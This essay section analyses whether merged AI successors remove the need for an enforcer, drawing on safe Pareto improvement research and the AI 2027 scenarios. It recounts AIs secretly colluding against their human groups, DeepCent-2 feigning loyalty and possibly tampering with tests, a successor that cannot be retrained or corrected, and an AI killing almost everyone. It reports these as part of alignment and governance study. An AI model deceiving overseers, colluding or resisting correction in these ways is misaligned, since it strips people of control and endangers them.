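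The idea grew out of *surrogate goals*, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center, a London research group, studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Suppose B might threaten to burn A's archive. A could build a successor that also hates anyone painting a certain rock blue, slightly more than it hates losing the archive. If B can extract the same concessions by threatening to paint the rock, and painting takes B fewer resources than burning, B should prefer that threat. B's bargaining position is no worse, and if B carries out the threat, A loses nothing that A originally cared about. This works only if B can verify that the successor is as likely to give in as A would have been.

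The parties could also simulate a war and accept the result, much as Dai's two countries might accept the roll of a die. In the running example, suppose A would win a real war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. A simulated war avoids that loss, so A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. If each still committed to its greedy demand half the time, as in the commitment race above, A's average payoff would rise from 0.575 to 0.6 and B's from 0.375 to 0.4.

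However, the simulation would give them a reason to behave differently. If B waits, A now gets 0.65 by committing instead of 0.6, and if B commits, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.55, so A always commits. B does the same. This is harmless as long as both honour the simulation, but an agent that made such demands of someone who refused to take part would end up in a real war.

### Renegotiation and its assumptions

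Oesterheld and Conitzer left open whether an agent that assigns probabilities to its rivals' strategies would want to join such a scheme. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each one contains a default program that bargains as its owner would have anyway.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
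3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it sticks to the default result.

Suppose A's default is to demand half the influence over the values of a new AI, while B's is to demand 80 percent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could propose that, if their demands conflict, each will try to seize control without using the device. Their demands would stay the same, but a disagreement would no longer destroy everything.

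DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that using such a program is never worse for an agent than using its default alone, given certain beliefs. The main belief is that nobody will treat the agent worse merely because it is willing to renegotiate.

But the agents could disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of improvements it would accept, and this set may depend on the other agent's program. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both agents at least their *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff each could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each assistant, so both do at least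 as well as if they had chosen the third slot.

An agent can safely offer this much because the fallback gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. The other side therefore can't exploit the offer by bargaining harder.

The value of the guarantee depends heavily on which deals are possible. If the possible deals give A between 0.55 and 0.65, the guaranteed payoffs are 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. These are slightly better than the ordinary war and much better than a war that leaves both with nothing. If either side could also agree to surrender everything, the lowest efficient payoff is 0 for each, and the guarantee is worthless.

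DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the programs can read each other exactly, that their owners submit them simultaneously, and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need simultaneous commitment, though this still needs checking. He also acknowledges that the 2024 design offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in this way, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

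Agents may also be tempted to demand more when failing to agree does less harm. DiGiovanni considers two safeguards against this. One requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The stricter one requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse to take part. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 percent without the prospect of a safe fallback, meets only the first requirement. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one is necessary.

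Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify afterwards. For some cases, they found efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but they proved that other cases are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large example quickly.

The agents could also lose the chance to use these improvements before they recognize its value. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills everyone who could give approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that has already bound itself to an unconditional demand may also be unable to adopt one. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, and says, based on anecdotal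 evidence, that current models mostly reason poorly about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has begun testing whether models will make commitments that rule out these improvements, but that a shortage of researchers is delaying the work.

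## Whether the guardian disappears or takes another form

Dai argues that a merger needs no enforcer because it leaves nobody to enforce an agreement against. Hobbes's covenants need one because each party keeps the power to break them. If agents A and B give all their resources to a joint successor and shut down, neither can go back on the deal. The successor could, but it has no reason to, because A and B gave it no aim other than the one they agreed on.

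The argument has three premises:

1. An agreement needs an enforcer only while someone has both the power to break it and something to gain by doing so.
2. After the merger, only the successor has that power.
3. The successor has nothing to gain.

The first premise fits the earlier model of fines, since an agent that gains nothing by defecting needs no fine to deter it.

The second premise is true of A and B as long as neither kept a hidden reserve, but they were not the only parties. Each acted for a group of people who can still steal, fight and build new AIs. The third premise holds only if the builders wrote the agreed values into the successor correctly.

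### What the successor still has to do

The table shows what happens to a guardian's functions after a merger.

| Function | Between A and B | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Unnecessary | Finding hidden machines, new AIs and planned attacks |
| Judging | Unnecessary | Settling people's disputes and applying the merged values to new cases |
| Punishing | Unnecessary | Stopping anyone who tries to wreck the arrangement |
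| Outsiders and newcomers | One agent acts for both | Defence, and terms for minds that appear later |
| Amending the rules | Possible only if the design allows it | Possible only if the design allows it |

A merger ends enforcement between the two agents, which is the problem Dai set out to solve. But a single machine now holds the guardian's remaining powers. A substitute removes the guardian only if nothing still holds those powers, so a merger does not remove it.

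A successor that controls all the world's resources is a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it broadly enough to cover an elected world government as well as a dictator or an AI.

A singleton is not always a guardian, though. If Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs merged in a universe with no other minds, the resulting singleton would have nobody to watch or judge, so the argument that merging eliminates the guardian would fully hold. The argument fails for agents that act for human groups, because those groups still exist after the merger.

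### Policing separate zones

The successor would have the most police work if the merged values favoured separate zones. It would have to draw the border, prevent raids across it, and decide whether someone born in A's zone may move to B's.

The merged agent could try to avoid this work by dividing itself into two agents, one for each zone, and then shutting down. That would recreate the situation the groups started in, with two powerful agents that have different values and nobody above them. If the merged agent instead kept enough force to stop either one from attacking the other, it would be their guardian.

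The successor might not respect the zones, either. Suppose A would gain 0.3 from ending a custom in B's zone, and B would lose 0.5. A successor that gives A weight *w* and B weight 1 − *w* ends the custom if 0.3*w* is greater than 0.5(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is above 0.625. With equal weights B keeps its custom, but only because B would lose more than A would gain. If B wants control of its zone regardless of A's preferences, the parties have to write that into the successor as a rule, and the successor has to interpret the rule.

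Worldwide aims also need enforcement. In the earlier example, the successor applied A's policy on animal farming everywhere. If that policy is a ban, some of B's people will still want to farm animals, and the successor will have to stop them.

### A guardian with no interests of its own

A defender of the merger can accept that the successor is a guardian but deny that this is a problem. An enforcer is dangerous because its interests differ from those of the people it governs. A king can take his subjects' land for himself, and an official can take bribes. A successor whose only goal is to maximize the merged utility function has no motive to do either.

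If the parties need a guardian to keep them honest, they seem to need a second one to keep the first honest, then a third, and so on. A successor that already shares the parties' aims would end this regress because it needs no guardian above it. This is a large advantage over Hobbes's sovereign and the best reason to build a successor instead of appointing an enforcer.

A successor with no interests of its own can still act against one of the groups. With linear utilities and weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it gives everything to A, even if its makers made no mistake. B would have accepted bad terms and would have no one to appeal to.

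Mistakes in the values would be worse, and how much damage they do depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose A and B agree on equal weights, but an error sets A's weight at 0.51. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, A gets

0.51² / (0.51² + 0.49²) ≈ 0.52

of the resources instead of 0.50. If their utilities are linear and they relied on a tie-breaking rule to divide the resources equally, the same error gives A everything, because there is no longer a tie to break.

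Omissions are harder to limit. If B's people care about their language but nobody included it in U<sub>B</sub>, the successor will let the language die for even a tiny gain in something it does count. People can protest, vote or emigrate when an ordinary government overlooks something, but under a successor that controls everything, they could do so only if its values or design allowed it.

### Drift and exact copies

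A successor whose values start out correct might not keep them. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined "super-minds" formed from many cooperating AIs. He warned that some members might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body. The super-mind would need defences against them.

A successor that runs many copies of itself has to monitor them, because small risks add up. If it runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per century of developing different aims, the chance that at least one does so within a century is about 63 percent.

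Copies that are supposed to be identical are much easier to monitor than a rival, because they can compare hashes of their programs and replace any that differ. They can also take a majority vote. If each of three copies independently has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is only about 0.03 percent. Neither check catches an error that all the copies started with, and comparing hashes doesn't work for copies that learn from experience, because they are supposed to become different.

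Distance makes this harder. Millidge points out that a mind the size of a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, would take minutes to complete a thought involving all its parts, because signals can't travel faster than light. To settle another star system, it would have to send a separate agent and trust that agent to keep the same aims. He suggests that how quickly such agents diverge limits how far one set of values can spread. Beyond that limit, there would again be several agents with different values.

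Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could preserve a set of goals and pursue it competently for millions of years or more. If they are right, a careful successor can largely prevent drift. But the same safeguards would also preserve any mistakes in its values. The successor could allow for correction, for example by consulting the groups every ten years, but each group would then have a reason to use the consultation to seek better terms for itself.

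### Consensus-1 as a worked case

The most detailed description of a joint successor comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In both of its endings, the two sides' superintelligent systems jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1, but for a different purpose in each.

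In the ending where the race continues, America and China both replace their old AIs with Consensus-1 under international monitoring. The public is told that it will want both countries to flourish. But the deal is a compromise between the two old AIs, neither of which ever shared the aims of its country's people, and Consensus-1 inherits the values of both. It has no rival, and it waits until it is sure of success before killing almost everyone in 2030.

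This Consensus-1 is a joint successor in Dai's sense, and it works perfectly as an agreement between two agents. They avoid a war, and neither betrays the other, without a separate enforcer.

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI, Safer-4, that shares its makers' aims. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers a deal. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In return for a few extra percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

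The two AIs then design a peace treaty to show the public. Consensus-1's overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, but it secretly enforces the private deal too. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with these.

This version is a guardian, because it watches for breaches and has the force to stop them. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that machines running the new AI would have to hunt down any secret data centres in their own country. They argue that the design removes the need for trust or goodwill between the two countries, because a country that broke the treaty would have to fight its own machines as well as the other country's.

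A simple model shows when that protection begins. Suppose strength depends only on the number of chips, and A has *s* times as many as B. Once both have replaced a fraction *r* of their chips, A can defect with *s*(1 − *r*) but faces *sr* + 1. If the two sides are equal and have replaced 30 percent, the defector has 0.7 against 1.3. If A has a fivefold advantage, as OpenBrain does at one point in this ending, A still has the larger force until both sides have replaced 40 percent. Until then, B depends on A preferring the deal to a war. A is outnumbered once both sides have replaced half their chips, however large its initial advantage.

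In the model, the new chips control weapons, and the chips' owners cannot cut off their electricity. The second assumption is doubtful, because a country planning to defect would probably shut down the power stations first.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that superintelligences could easily bind a successor to a treaty, provided someone has already solved how to give such systems the intended aims. This is again the third premise of the elimination argument. They also compare predicting the strategy of AIs that surpass people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They do not recommend the events in either ending. The scenario can show how the parts of the argument would fit together, but it is not evidence that they would work.

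A follow-up scenario from 2026, written with help from the same group, reaches a similar ending from a different starting point. Three AIs divide the resources of space. One gets 50 percent, another gets 25 percent, and the third, which acts for the United States and its allies, gets the remaining 25 percent. Consensus-1 again enforces a public treaty and the private division.

Making enough special chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and search for hidden machines. The joint enforcer therefore depends on ordinary but enormously expensive arms inspection until it is ready. Even then, the three AIs are only fairly sure that they gave Consensus-1 the aims they intended.

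The follow-up compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. Its author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the world or only the limits of his imagination.

One reader imagines Consensus-1 with a robotic police force that enforces property rights in space. Another predicts that human officials could not audit its decisions and would end up merely ratifying them, a problem that the scenarios share.

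### Whether people can check their agents' deal

Secure joint construction lets each agent check that the successor has the values the agents agreed on, but it does not let either group check that its own agent asked for the right values. If the utility function that agent A contributes differs from what A's group wants, a successor built exactly as agreed will still pursue the wrong goals.

Suppose each agent secretly cares about research projects that neither group wants. A deal can then be better for both agents and worse for both groups. The payoffs in the table are invented.

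| | Group A | Group B | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most resources go to research | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both agents prefer the second deal, so it could pass every test they set each other. Better verification between the agents makes it easier for them to rely on this deal but does not help the groups.

Each group could ask the other side's agent for help, since a rival has a reason to expose a dishonest negotiator. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats warn the Chinese and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by Safer-4, using their own older AIs. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the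 data centres where the tests ran, since a disloyal DeepCent-2 could have tampered with the results.

Lie detectors don't help either, because China would not trust American ones, and its own AIs might have sabotaged the Chinese ones. The warning was true, but the people it was meant to protect had no way to confirm it. Once A's and B's agents have made a secret deal, neither agent has any reason to give such a warning.

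Yudkowsky expects this problem to be general. He argues that people can't join agreements between superintelligences, partly because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition.

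Hanson's doubt is reasonable where there are many AIs, but the groups here have only a few. Two dishonest agents are enough to make the second deal in the table, and they can carry it out without merging.

People could protect themselves better by making sure their agent shares their aims before the talks begin. They would then not need to understand every step of the negotiation. In the ending where Safer-4 is loyal, it reports the whole secret bargain to the White House, and its side does well out of the deal.

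One loyal agent cannot make up for disloyal ones, though. In the 2026 follow-up, the American system is loyal and negotiates competently, but three quarters of space still goes to AIs that represent no group of people.

### An off switch for the successor

A group that doubts its agent will want an off switch for it. But as Dai noted in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, having one would seemingly rule out a merger with an AI that nobody can shut down.

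Consensus-1's duty to enforce the treaty takes precedence over later orders and any attempt to retrain it, so neither government can order it to ignore a breach. But this also means that neither can correct a mistake.

Each way of sharing the switch has a weakness. If either group can use it alone, both are protected against a flaw, but each can threaten to use it, and the group that would suffer less from a shutdown can demand better terms. If the switch works only when both groups agree, neither can use it as a threat, but a group will not help correct a flaw that favours it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the successor has a serious flaw, and half of such flaws would harm only one group. A switch that needs both groups would leave a 5 percent chance of a flaw that they can't correct, even if they noticed every flaw in time. The groups could give the switch to a neutral committee,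 but it would then have final authority over the successor and become the guardian.

Using the switch would also leave the groups without the agents that used to protect them. They would need a plan for dividing the successor's resources and some way to enforce it.

Dai later described a way for obedient AIs to coordinate without merging their utility functions, or even having explicit ones. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he suggested that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of an economy than any company does today. An off switch would not prevent coordination within such a bloc, because all the copies obey the person who holds it. That person would be a human guardian with their own interests, and the bloc would still have to deal with other blocs.

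### Outsiders and new minds

A merger gives weight only to the parties that negotiate it. If the weights reflect what each party could get by fighting, a group with no powerful agent gets no weight, and its welfare depends on whether the merging parties care about it. In *AI 2027*, most of the world's countries can only watch the two sides' buildup. A powerful outsider would get better treatment, but there would be no guardian above it and the merged agent, so every question about the original parties would arise again between these two.

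Another difficulty is how to count new minds. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a society with superintelligent AI would have to decide collectively, among other things, what rights digital minds have and whether people may make unlimited copies of themselves. Suppose A and B have a million members each, and the successor weights every mind equally. If each member of A makes eight copies, A has nine million minds and 90 percent of the weight. B would have to copy its own members to keep its half.

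Fixing each group's total weight would remove the incentive to make copies. But then each of A's nine million minds would count for a ninth as much as one of B's, including copies that had lived separate lives for centuries. A mind that belonged to neither group would have no weight. Founders could write a rule for admitting such minds, but the successor would still have to judge who qualifies.

### Shared law or shared values

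Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the arrival of robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need their neighbours to respect property, but not to share their values. He argues that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on their savings in whatever strange world the robots built.

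In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that large-scale peace depends mostly on making commitments and monitoring important acts, and very little on empathy. He recommends that people and robots live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that they share institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible. Robots that attacked people's property rights would then weaken the rules that protected their own.

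Dai replied that AIs that could merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. The protection Hanson describes depends on the robots needing that law, so if they don't, working to preserve it for people's sake is probably futile. This objection is strong because a law that applies only to people lasts only as long as the merged successor wants it to.

A commenter who agreed with Dai pointed to colonial history. European states fought one another constantly, but divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected the Europeans' treaties and balance of power to protect his people too would have been disastrously wrong. The example also shows that even if no one merges, a law that already works well among the powerful can exclude other people.

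Hanson also doubted that matching values would be enough for good coordination. Dai found this puzzling, because he thought most real-world coordination costs came from differences in values. Some cases clearly support Hanson. Suppose two copies of one successor can't communicate, and each has to choose one of two damaged power stations to repair. They have the same aim, but if they choose at random, both go to the same station half the time.

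A rule agreed in advance would solve this coordination problem, and neither copy would have any reason to break it. Such failures call for planning and communication, and punishment would not help. Hanson is right that shared values don't guarantee coordination, but that is little evidence that merged agents would need an enforcer among themselves.

One reader of *Prefer Law To Values* objected that if people can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. This is probably true, but law may be more forgiving of mistakes. When many agents with different values share a legal system, one with bad values faces resistance from all the others, whereas nobody could resist a singleton with bad values. That advantage lasts only while there are several powers, so the dispute depends partly on how soon AIs could merge.

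### Gradual merging

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and has debated Dai online, expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating. He thinks some will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but that people will hand over control of the world while AIs are only modestly better at coordinating. He expects power to become concentrated gradually, so people could see the harm and pull back before it became extreme. He also thinks that law and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents of unequal power, because even the strong usually lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war.

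He adds that being able to cooperate may not always be an advantage, because natural selection often favours organisms that benefit from others' cooperation and give nothing in return. Dai answers that he meant cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual, such as a merger in which both sides give up their resources.

Gradual change would give people more time to respond, but they would still have to use it. A group that slowed its own AI because mergers were becoming dangerous would fall behind groups that didn't, so groups deciding whether to pull back would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement to do so would itself need enforcing. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest while human governments can still enforce agreements with one another. It also barely covers the period after the handover, when AIs might keep improving until they could merge.

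Millidge thinks that a world of many AIs could turn into a singleton by merging. He suggests that ancient empires stopped growing because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want his throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send an exact copy of itself instead. Without that limit, joining a growing super-mind might become more attractive than staying independent. He calls the singleton a fixed point because a world that reaches one doesn't leave it. Even a 1 percent chance of a complete merger per decade would make one more likely than not within about 700 years.

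He is more hopeful about what such a mind would value. A mind that grew by persuading others to join would have to offer them something, so it would hold some combination of their values. It could hardly care only about paperclips. He compares this to liberal societies, which grew partly because people with different beliefs could live in them.

When minds join, this protects those that are free to refuse. It does little for people who have nothing the super-mind needs, and once the super-mind has absorbed all its rivals, it no longer has to attract anyone. Millidge himself says the super-mind might not be so great for people, and that he has no good answers about what they should do. He suggests making as many AIs as possible share human aims before any merging starts, and linking human brains more directly to the AIs.

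He also describes a temporary arrangement modelled on slime moulds, whose cells can live separately, join to reproduce, and then disperse. Agents might likewise merge for one project and separate afterwards. A and B could build a joint agent to settle a border or defend against an outsider, and get their resources back when it finished. But they would have to be sure that it would return them. If they kept enough force to compel it, they would also have enough to fight each other while it worked.
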